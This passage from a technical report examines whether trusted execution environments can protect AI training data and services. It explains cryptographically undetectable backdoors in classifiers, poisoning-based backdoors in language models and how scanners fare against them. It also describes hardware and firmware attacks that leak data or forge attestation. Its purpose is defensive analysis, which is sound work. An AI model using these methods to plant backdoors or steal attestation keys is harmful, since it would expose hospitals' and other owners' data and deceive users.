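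The statement also has to cover the random numbers, which training uses to set the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor by manipulating only these numbers, even if the code and data are exactly what the client ordered. They suggest that the client supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. In a TEE, the program can draw them from the processor, but the client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

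Goldwasser and colleagues were discussing cryptographic proofs of correct training, which don't require a TEE but take considerably more computation than the training itself. Attested training adds much less overhead, judging by the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode.

Both approaches work best when the client knows exactly what the trainer should run. A client who hires a company for its expertise has no specification to check the company's program against. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it open. Attestation can prove that the company ran the program it named, but someone still has to read that program to see what it does.

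A signed model gives the buyer less information but is easier to provide. Like the checksums Wen and colleagues recommend, a publisher's signature lets the buyer detect a tampered copy but not a backdoor that the publisher planted. The buyer must decide whether to approve one exact file or anything the publisher signs. Ryoan's prototype identifies the programs it confines by the key that signed them. This makes updates easy, but it means the prototype also accepts any harmful version signed with that key.

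Ryoan also gives users a list of the programs that processed their data. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that Ryoan can't verify that those programs did what their makers claimed, but users can check the list if a version later turns out to be faulty. Signed records of a model's origin are useful for the same reason. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) lists guarantees for the full machine-learning pipeline as future work. That pipeline runs from data preparation to retraining, so a record that begins with the finished model misses the stages where most backdoors enter.

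### Backdoors that scanners provably cannot detect

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an owner who scans a model for backdoors before measuring it can't always find them. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the model as much as it likes without finding an application that reveals the backdoor.

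Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. The model contains only the public key, so someone who reads all the weights still can't create an input that triggers the backdoor, even after seeing earlier ones.

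This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The construction is undetectable only to someone testing the model through queries, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone inspecting the weights. An inspector might therefore find a suspicious circuit but be unable to activate it.

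Their second construction resists inspection of the weights as well. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which a network's first layer consists of random weights followed by cosines, and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the cosines so that each one changes sign:

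cos(t + π) = −cos(t)

The model's decision depends on the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines, so it flips too. No efficient test, even one that uses the training data, can distinguish the altered weights from unaltered ones unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers believe. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, based on the assumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

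These proofs are narrower than the claim that nobody can detect backdoors. The construction that resists inspection covers two simple types of network, not modern language models, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoors would survive further training. Anyone who sees one triggered input can also work out the key by subtracting the original input from it. The backdoors in these proofs change a classification and don't release data, although a signature check could presumably control access to a stored record just as well.

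An owner can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who expects this defence can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the owner can't keep adding noise to match it because too much makes the model useless.

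### What scanners can still find

Recent results are better for defenders when the attacker controls only the training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Blocking individual triggers doesn't help much if the attacker can keep producing new ones, so the defender needs to recover the rule.

The proof starts from the fact that a model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model won't learn it either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the model gets information about the key only through the labels.

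Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, the same as guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

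Three published text backdoors gave similar results. The attackers' accuracy was 86% and the defenders' was 84% when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

The defender in these tests received correctly labelled triggers, which a real owner may not have. Kaneko therefore also tried Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The backdoors in this test required up to ten secret strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels, and with three to eight, roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the backdoor's known response, a fixed sentence. An owner looking for a backdoor that leaks data wouldn't know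 what response to search for.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who write the training code, edit the weights or manipulate the random numbers, as many of the attackers in earlier sections do. It also doesn't cover backdoors that depend on a malicious chip, such as HAMLOCK, which model scanners missed in 2025 tests.

Attested training can make scanning more useful by limiting how an attacker can plant a backdoor. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor enters through a route other than the labels, such as the weights or the random numbers. Suppose a TEE attests that a public program trained the model from scratch, using random numbers from the processor, and that nobody edited the weights afterwards. An attacker who can then change only the labels can't plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to recover. This result doesn't cover an attacker who can also tailor the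 training inputs to a secret key. The defender also still has to find enough examples of the trigger.

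## Whether a trusted execution environment can keep an AI service running

A cloud operator who can't read a hospital's notes inside a TEE can still switch off the machine that processes them. The operator's hypervisor controls how much processor time and memory the confidential virtual machine gets, and it also carries the network traffic. An operator who wanted to harm the service without being noticed could slow it down, since users can't easily tell a server denied resources from a busy one.

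### What the chipmakers exclude

The companies that make the chips for confidential AI servers all leave denial of service by the hypervisor out of their security goals. Intel says that protecting a confidential virtual machine from it "is not a security objective of Intel TDX". Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists availability among the things AMD's equivalent doesn't protect, because the "Hypervisor retains control of resource allocation and scheduling". Nertney and Mandakolathur of Nvidia list "Denial of service attacks" as out of scope and give the example of a malicious hypervisor that cuts off the GPU's power or the customer's network.

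Cloud providers would be unlikely to accept a trusted execution environment that kept them from shutting down a customer's workload, because they have to be able to reclaim a machine from a customer who stops paying or clear a server that is about to fail. Chipmakers therefore focus on protecting the provider's systems from the customer. With Intel's technology, a confidential virtual machine can't deny service to the hypervisor. Nvidia works with cloud providers to ensure that a malicious customer can't crash the host or leave a GPU unusable for the next customer.

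The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, points out that a privileged attacker can shut down any virtual machine, confidential or not. It advises customers to consider this when they choose a provider.

A TEE does keep secrets safe during a shutdown. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the memory keys disappear when the virtual machine ends or the GPU resets. The customer loses any unsaved data, such as conversations in progress, but the operator can't read that data either.

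A backdoor that slows a model by lengthening its output works the same inside a TEE as outside. The hardware will run the model whether it generates 500 tokens or 16,000, so the owner still needs output caps and quotas in the serving software.

### How protection adds ways to fail

On an ordinary server, an attacker who alters data on its way from the CPU to the GPU can change the model's answers. In confidential mode, the sender attaches an authentication tag to each encrypted message and the receiver recomputes it. If the tags differ, decryption fails and the program gets an error. Both sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so replaying an old message causes the same error. An attacker who can reach only the staging area in shared memory can no longer falsify an answer but can still interrupt the service, which is usually less harmful to a hospital than a false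 answer.

An integrity check can also bring down much more than the program it protects. In 2017, researchers demonstrated SGX-Bomb, an attack on Intel processors that hashed their protected memory. The attacker's program used Rowhammer to flip a bit inside its own enclave. When the processor next read that memory, it detected the mismatch and locked up until someone restarted the machine. On a shared server, one customer could have stopped everyone's work this way.

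Secure boot can cause outages too. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a server halts during start-up if its operating system loader's certificate is no longer valid. The confidential virtual machine repeats most of the server's checks, and the GPU runs no customer programs until attestation succeeds. If a vendor revokes a certificate by mistake, a sound machine won't start.

A service that is already running should survive an outage of the verifier, but the operator can't restart machines or add new ones until the verifier is back, which is a problem if demand is heavy during the outage. New users whose software relies on the same verifier also have to wait.

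A separate key server adds another dependency. An owner who doesn't trust the cloud provider with the model's key has to keep it elsewhere, and ANSSI warns that the whole system then stops if the cloud, the key server or the link between them fails. Suppose each of the three works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. A service that constantly needs all three is available for this share of the time:

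0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

Expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 26. The increase would be far smaller for a service that fetches its key only at start-up.

Security updates can also reduce the number of machines a customer can use. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) explains that Intel gives each trusted component a version number. After fixing a serious flaw, Intel can make attestation show the older versions as less secure. A customer who accepts only current versions will then reject every machine the provider hasn't updated, and must either make do with less capacity or accept older versions.

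Early software for Nvidia's H100 needed a fresh number, called an initialization vector, for each encrypted message, and Nvidia's release notes list as a known issue that the application would crash if these numbers ran out. The software also couldn't replace its encryption keys, so customers had to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to get new ones. By August 2025, the software replaced keys automatically. Both this flaw and SGX-Bomb show that the protection itself can cause an outage, though neither is recorded as having caused one in a real AI service.

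Intel has also added live migration, which helps with uptime by letting a provider move a running confidential virtual machine to another server before repairing or updating the first. A small helper virtual machine on each server first checks the other server's attestation against a policy. The hypervisor then copies the encrypted memory while the confidential machine runs, pauses the machine briefly to transfer the processor's state, and resumes it at the destination.

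The hypervisor still carries out live migration, so migration helps only if the provider cooperates. According to Swidowski and colleagues, live migration and support for nested virtual machines also added 34,862 lines of code to the trusted module that every TDX customer depends on. To migrate an AI service, the provider would presumably also need a way to move the weights and conversations held on an attached GPU.

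### Designs that guarantee processor time

Some TEEs for small devices protect availability. With Arm TrustZone, a manufacturer can put a timer or a peripheral under the secure world's control. A watchdog timer, for example, restarts the device unless a program in the secure world regularly resets it. Malware that has taken over the normal operating system can't turn the timer off, so it can't prevent the restart. The device can then load clean software if the manufacturer has provided any, but the service stops in the meantime.

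Aion, a research design from 2021, guarantees processor time on a microcontroller. A small scheduler runs in its own enclave, and the hardware limits how long any program can block interruptions. Protected programs therefore get processor time within a fixed period, even if an attacker controls all the other software. RT-TEE, from 2022, does something similar with TrustZone. Its secure world schedules the critical tasks and controls access to the sensors and motors they need. The researchers tested RT-TEE on a real drone.

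Neither design covers AI accelerators. A drone with a protected flight controller could still hit a tree if malware kept its accelerator busy and delayed obstacle detection. A data-centre version would also have to guarantee accelerator time, memory and network access, but no chip can guarantee its own electricity supply.

### What ETSI's platform standard requires

ETSI's specification TS 104 033, published in May 2026, sets security requirements for platforms that run AI applications in data centres or at the edge (on machines close to where the data originates). It uses "shall" for requirements a platform must meet to conform and "should" for recommendations. Apart from those on accelerator quotas and recovery after a failure, almost all its provisions on availability are recommendations.

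| Platform function | Wording | What a TEE contributes | What else the platform needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated processing of models and data | Shall | Provides it | Sound software inside the TEE |
| Protected link between CPU and accelerator | Should | Provides it if the accelerator has a confidential mode | A compatible CPU |
| Separate accelerator shares with quotas | Shall | Keeps tenants' data apart | Hardware partitions or whole GPUs, and enforced quotas |
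| Resilience against denial of service | Should | Nothing | Output caps, spare capacity and other hosts |
| Monitoring of accelerator health | Should | Nothing | Sensors, and software that can move work |
| Safe mode | Should | Can verify the restored software | A separate recovery system |
| Recovery of interrupted training | Shall | Keeps saved copies secret | Frequent copies, available keys and spare accelerators |
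| Inspection of outputs for sensitive data | Should | Can hide the detector's data from the operator | A detector that recognises leaks |

The quota rule protects tenants from slow-down backdoors in other tenants' models. The platform has to reserve each tenant's share of an accelerator and keep the tenant within its quota. ETSI recommends enforcing this in hardware, with computing units and memory set aside for each tenant, rather than letting tenants take turns. If one tenant's model never stops generating output, the others keep their shares. Nvidia's confidential mode separates tenants by assigning whole GPUs to one virtual machine, which is wasteful for a tenant who needs only a fraction of a GPU.

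The rule doesn't protect users of the affected model, because they all draw on the same tenant's share. It doesn't protect a tenant from the operator either, since the operator's administrators set the quotas. ETSI also labelled the detailed requirements "Example". Examples in a standard don't normally impose obligations, so a vendor could argue that these requirements aren't binding.

The ETSI specification's only recommendation on denial of service is that model processing be resilient and stay available "under various conditions". It doesn't specify a load that the platform must withstand, so a buyer has nothing to test against. It also adopts ETSI's baseline rules for consumer devices, but all three rules on outages in that baseline are recommendations too.

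Health monitoring tracks each accelerator's temperature, power use and similar readings. When a reading is abnormal, the platform should automatically slow the chip down or move its work elsewhere. This prevents worse faults, but a model with an energy backdoor could in principle trigger the slowdown by making the chip run hot. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode restricts outside management to basic health data and disables performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. The operator can presumably still detect overheating, but the tenant has to find out from inside the virtual machine why a model has become slow.

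In safe mode, an attacked or disrupted platform runs only a minimal set of tasks, including restoring itself to a known state. ETSI suggests building this on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The controller suits recovery because it keeps working when the main system doesn't. Nvidia's GPUs in confidential mode block it from reaching tenants' data, but whoever controls it can still switch off the power. A safe mode built this way therefore helps an honest operator recover from an attack but can't protect a customer from a hostile operator.

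ETSI's firmest requirement on availability is that a platform that trains models must detect faults in its chips, servers and network, restore the training run to the moment of the fault, and resume as soon as the platform has recovered. In practice, training programs save copies of their state, called checkpoints, at intervals, and when a fault occurs they lose the work done since the last one. If 1,000 GPUs save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a fault loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 250 GPU-hours. More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss but take more time and storage.

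A TEE complicates recovery because the checkpoints have to stay encrypted. A key sealed to one chip is lost if that chip fails, and a key held on a server is available only if that server is working when the replacement chip starts. Restoring a checkpoint also restores any backdoor already in the saved model, so the owner should keep older checkpoints and a record of what went into each.

ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, a service that inspects a model's results so that outsiders can't infer sensitive data from them. The service should work with any type of model, without access to its internals, and add little delay. It should also detect energy and latency attacks. Of ETSI's recommendations, this one most directly addresses backdoors that leak training data through queries, and Luzon and colleagues' tests of output checks support it.

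The annex on the detection component is less helpful. It describes analysing the queries and samples sent to the model but doesn't mention the model's answers. A vendor who built only what it describes could miss the leak.

A platform can conform to TS 104 033 without a safe mode, health monitoring, output inspection or any demonstrated resilience to denial of service. Buyers who need these have to write them into the contract, preferably with figures for load and recovery time.

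### A second host, and a second model

To keep a service running when its operator is hostile or offline, the owner needs a second host run by a different operator. If two hosts each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about half a minute a year. But if both constantly depend on one key server that also works 99.9% of the time, downtime rises to about 9 hours a year. The owner therefore has to duplicate the key server and the verifier too.

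Using chips from different makers protects against a hardware trojan or a remote shutdown that affects only one maker's chips. It takes more work, because each maker has its own attestation format and reference values, and the model may need different software on each maker's chips. The owner also has to release the model's key to more machines and trust more companies with it.

None of this helps if both hosts run the same backdoored model, because the same trigger will slow both. The owner then needs a fallback model with a different origin, even if it is smaller and less accurate.

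## Attacks on trusted execution environments and the trust they place in the manufacturer

An operator can switch off a TEE but isn't supposed to read what is inside. Researchers have regularly bypassed that protection over the past ten years, as ANSSI points out. The harm to a training set depends on what the attacker gets. Some attacks reveal a few facts about the data while a program processes it, and others yield a secret key. The most useful key to an attacker is the one that signs attestation reports, because it lets them pass off an ordinary program as a TEE and ask the owner for the whole training set.

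### What an operator can learn by watching

A program in a TEE shares the processor's caches and other internal parts with the operator's software. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the hypervisor decides when to interrupt the program and can time the program's operations. According to ANSSI, attackers can run an enclave one instruction at a time, and chipmakers don't claim to prevent leaks through performance counters or the pattern of memory pages a program uses.

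How much these side channels reveal depends on the program. An image network does nearly the same work on every picture, so the memory pages it reads reveal little. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table. A row of 4,096 16-bit numbers, for example, takes up 8,192 bytes, or two standard memory pages. An operator who sees which pages the program reads could often work out the token and reconstruct training text. This applies to training on a CPU, whereas on a confidential GPU the lookup normally happens in the GPU's own memory, where the host can't observe it.

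Memory encryption also has a side channel. Server processors from Intel and AMD always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when an address holds a value it held before. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights this way. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) cite another, CipherSteal, which steals the input data of neural networks inside TEEs. During training, those inputs would be the training records. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which prevents software from using this channel.

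Shen and Qin also describe attacks that use a processor's power-monitoring interface and performance counters to extract cryptographic keys. Such a key may let an attacker decrypt the stored dataset without watching the training.

### Making the processor go wrong

A fault attack makes a processor skip a step or perform it incorrectly. In 2021 researchers disturbed the voltage of AMD's secure processor, which is built into the chip and signs attestation reports, so that it accepted their firmware without a valid signature. According to Shen and Qin, the method could extract attestation secrets from three generations of AMD chips, but an attacker usually has to open the machine.

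Other attacks need only software. CacheWarp undoes some of the recent changes to a virtual machine's memory. EntrySign loads unauthorised microcode, the lowest-level program in the processor. RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026) interfere with the host machine's start-up, before the hardware has finished setting up its protections. An attacker who used one of these to make a password check succeed could log in to the virtual machine and copy the training set as an administrator would.

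AMD has responded to flaws of this kind with updates. As with Intel's updates, the owner can refuse machines whose attestation report shows an older version, as long as the attacker can't forge the report.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

The memory bus connects the processor to its memory modules. Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped it in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). The processor doesn't encrypt the addresses it sends over the bus, so they could read them and follow a program's access patterns. The equipment for tapping the bus seemed out of reach for most attackers, since earlier work had put its cost at about $170,000.

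BadRAM, published in 2024, was much cheaper. It altered the data that specifies a memory module's size, so that the module appeared to have twice its real capacity. Two addresses then led to the same memory cell, and the attacker could reach protected memory through the second. AMD's current firmware checks for such duplicates at start-up and records the check in the attestation report.

Three attacks published in October 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

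| Attack | Memory type | TEEs attacked | What the device does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects reads and writes | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Records encrypted traffic | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |

The Battering RAM device behaves normally during start-up, so it passes the check for duplicate addresses. A switch then makes it redirect protected addresses, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. WireTap changes nothing in memory but extracts cryptographic keys from memory traffic, as Underhill (2025) explains in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.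 Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that both attacks defeat attestation as well as confidentiality.

*TEE.fail* extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write that hobbyists could build their device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system to steer the secrets onto the one memory channel the device can monitor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that calls it a three-minute attack.

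The team used the device to steal the key with which an Intel machine vouches for its attestation reports. To sign something, the processor picks a fresh secret number k and processes it in small pieces. For each piece it reads one entry from a table in memory. Because equal data give equal ciphertext, an observer who recorded the encrypted entries as the processor wrote them can recognise each one when the processor reads it back. The order of the entries reveals k. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, the private key d then follows from public values:

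d = (s · k − z) / r

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is the hash of the signed message, and the division uses the scheme's modular arithmetic. One signature was enough to recover the key of a fully updated machine, and the team could then use it to sign reports for programs that ran outside any TEE.

A data owner who received such a report would release the training set's decryption key to a program the attacker could read freely. The attacker wouldn't need to extract records one by one or run the real training program at all.

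Chuang and colleagues also got around Nvidia's GPU attestation, without extracting a GPU's key. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer alongside their forged Intel report, and both passed, although the workload ran with no TEE protection. The GPU attestation was accurate for the GPU that produced it, but only the CPU's attestation could show that this GPU was running the workload.

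On AMD's newest servers, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine, even with ciphertext hiding on, because that feature doesn't cover the bus. According to Unmitigated Risk, the attack also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but the researchers' own summary describes only keys belonging to software in the virtual machine.

### "Out of scope"

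Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

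The chipmakers had excluded physical attacks from their threat models long before 2025, so they broke no promise. The exclusion is reasonable if the adversary is another customer, a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, or an employee who works remotely, but much less so if the adversary is the cloud company. Asad and colleagues note that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. The threat model covers attacks the company makes through the hypervisor but not physical attacks on the machines, so a company that wanted a customer's training set could use its physical access.

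The distinction is also weak for employees. A technician could fit an interposer while the server is off, and a colleague who controls the host could use it once the server is running. Asad and colleagues nevertheless count technicians who handle switched-off hardware among the people a customer needn't trust.

Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers used stronger, non-deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to 1 TB. A large training run needs that larger capacity, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining it with non-deterministic encryption requires more research.

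Some services have instead begun to check a chip's location, accepting attestation only from processors known to be in a secure data centre or from a list of individually approved chips. *Proof of Cloud*, a 2025 proposal, aims to give customers of confidential virtual machines this kind of assurance. A location check would stop an attacker who runs a doctored server at home, which is a danger for blockchain networks that let anyone join. It can't protect a customer such as a hospital from the company that owns the approved data centre.

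### A signing secret taken by software

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that reaches the root of AMD's attestation without physical access. It works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, both of which a cloud operator has.

AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and each firmware version gets a different secret derived from it. In simplified form, version v receives:

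seed(v) = the root seed hashed 255 − v times

Version 10's secret is the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 11's is the seed hashed 244 times. Because nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who breaks version 10 can't compute version 11's secret. Anyone who has the root seed can compute the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin used a firmware-loading flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so an attacker can set a fuse and check whether the derived key changes. If it does, the bit was 0. Repeating this for each fuse recovers all 256 bits. A second method gets the chip to load malicious firmware labeled as a newer version.

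An attacker with the seed can forge a report for any firmware version, including one that AMD hasn't released yet, so requiring the latest version doesn't protect a data owner from a compromised Milan chip. The read-only program at the root of the chip can't be changed after manufacture, so the cautious course is to stop accepting reports from Milan processors. The owner then can't use any older capacity that the provider still runs on them.

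*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, a 2026 paper, argues that forging an attestation requires cutting-edge expertise in hardware security. Finding such an attack does require that expertise, but repeating one is easier, especially since Shen and Qin have published their complete code.

### What researchers could check in Nvidia's GPUs

An attacker who breaks into a confidential virtual machine also gets the data it sends to its GPU, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues count every attack on the CPU's TEE as an attack on the GPU's TEE.

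They also examined the connection itself, on an H100, and identified six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What a hostile host can see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Command contents stay encrypted, but queue positions are open, so the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents stay encrypted, but the time taken can reveal the size of larger transfers |
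| Reports of memory faults | The moment a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Some queue markers, which the host might alter |
| Erasing of freed memory | The commands and the signal that erasing has finished, which the host can alter |
| CUDA programs, including user data and weights | Unknown |

The confirmed leaks reveal when the GPU is working and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but none exposes a training record. The erasure signal is unprotected, so a false signal could leave old data in GPU memory, but that memory stays behind the firewall, and the GPU wipes it during a reset before the host can see it.

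The last row matters most for a training set, but because that software is closed, Gu, Valdez and colleagues could only describe how it should protect the data. Even basic facts were hard to establish. For example, a talk on the Hopper design and Nvidia's patents differ on which of the chip's security processors handles attestation. The researchers also tested only a single GPU, not the groups of GPUs that large models need. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed coordination data.

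### Models only partly inside the TEE

Phones and many office machines have no confidential GPU, so designers still use designs like Slalom, which mask the data before an ordinary GPU multiplies it. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that a time-saving shortcut in several of these designs destroys their security, even if the TEE itself is perfect.

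Calculating the correction W · m for a new mask m takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE wanted to avoid. The designs therefore prepare a small set of K masks and their corrections in advance, and mix them with fresh random numbers α for each request:

m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The correction is the same mixture of the stored corrections, so computing it takes very little work. But the masks are no longer fully random. If K is 2 and the data are points in three-dimensional space, every mask lies in one plane, and any part of the data perpendicular to that plane remains visible. Data in a language model have thousands of dimensions, and the masks cover only a few of them. An attacker who collects many requests can identify those few and separate the masks from the data.

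One of the designs, TransLinkGuard, stores the model's weights on the GPU in a secret shuffled order. Saini and colleagues recovered the order for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. Their method also worked for a model with 405 billion parameters. An attacker who recovers the order has the white-box access that the TEE was supposed to prevent, and can read any training records hidden in the weights.

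Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, mix test inputs with real ones to catch a GPU that returns false results. They build every test from ten stored examples. An attacker can therefore recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Fresh masks for every request would repair the confidentiality flaw, but would require the slow calculation the designers were trying to avoid. An owner with access to a confidential GPU can avoid the problem by running the whole model inside the TEE.

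### A leaked key or a trojan at the manufacturer

In all these attacks the manufacturer is honest. According to Asad and colleagues, a customer of SEV-SNP has to believe that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys secret, distributes authentic certificates and has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware. They describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. Intel's and Nvidia's customers make a similar exchange.

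A thief who steals one chip's key can impersonate that chip until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key. If the thief copies the manufacturer's own signing key instead, they can certify chips that don't exist. Every report attributed to such a chip would pass, and the verifier's records would look normal, so nobody would know that a key needed to be revoked.

A hardware trojan could have the same effect without a stolen key. AMD's secure processor creates each virtual machine's memory key with a random number generator on the chip. If a hidden change made those numbers predictable to whoever made it, that person could decrypt memory traffic recorded from the bus, and attestation would still succeed. ANSSI counts foundries, equipment makers and anyone with the power to coerce a supplier among such attackers, and notes that the threat model of confidential computing explicitly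 excludes all of them.

Open designs are one proposed answer, and some evidence suggests that they help. An early audit by AMD and Google found several flaws in the secure processor's firmware. After AMD published part of that firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found more, including typing errors and missing checks on inputs. The protection of the root seed remained undocumented, and Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer it to find the missing write protection. Publication reveals some of the manufacturer's trade secrets, and somebody has to pay skilled reviewers. Reviewers can show that a design is sound, but not that the foundry built that design.

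Independent inspection of finished chips addresses that gap only for the few samples a buyer is willing to destroy, and it can't reveal whether someone has copied a key, because copying leaves no mark on the chip.

Using several vendors helps only if an attacker has to compromise all of them. Suppose each of two manufacturers has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The risk of exposure is about 2% if compromising either one is enough, and 0.01% if the attacker needs both. Pairing an Intel CPU with an Nvidia GPU carries the higher risk, because both chips handle the unencrypted data. To make the attacker need both, the owner would have to split each record into two random-looking shares, give one to each manufacturer's TEE and train without ever joining them. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. Running the same job on both manufacturers'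 hardware and comparing the results takes only roughly twice the computation of a single run, and could detect a chip that falsifies results but not one that leaks data.

For outside certification, a laboratory with access to confidential designs would evaluate the TEE. Common Criteria, the main international scheme for such evaluations, has no profile for TEEs that run code remotely and prove it by attestation. ANSSI has certified several TEEs, but none of this kind, and says that Intel's, AMD's and Arm's confidential-computing platforms have had no Common Criteria evaluation. A certificate would prove that a particular version met stated requirements when examined, but each security update changes the version, and evaluations are slow and costly. An evaluator could also audit how a manufacturer stores its keys, which inspecting a chip cannot reveal, but would still be unlikely to find a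 well-hidden trojan.

### What ANSSI would rely on it for

ANSSI published its position on confidential computing on 1 October 2025, a few weeks before TEE.fail. It considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence that makes it harder for other customers or highly privileged malware to attack, and recommends using confidential virtual machines wherever they are available. But it doesn't consider the technology secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It tells customers who fear such an administrator to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in premises they control.

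Part of ANSSI's reasoning concerns how cloud providers deploy confidential computing, rather than flaws in the chips. On the cloud services it reviewed, customers can't verify every step of a confidential virtual machine's startup. The provider supplies the first firmware and often doesn't let customers review it, so a rogue administrator could insert code there. Many customers also send their data to the provider's own databases or key services, which means they must trust the provider again. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing can't by itself meet the relevant requirements of SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services.

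This advice is stricter than the chipmakers' marketing, and the attacks published since then support it. But a hospital that follows it by training on its own servers has to buy accelerators, employ people who can run them and guard the room, and it loses the cloud's spare capacity. ANSSI still recommends using a TEE on such dedicated hardware. An outsider who breaks into the host would have to defeat the TEE as well, and has no way to reach the memory bus.
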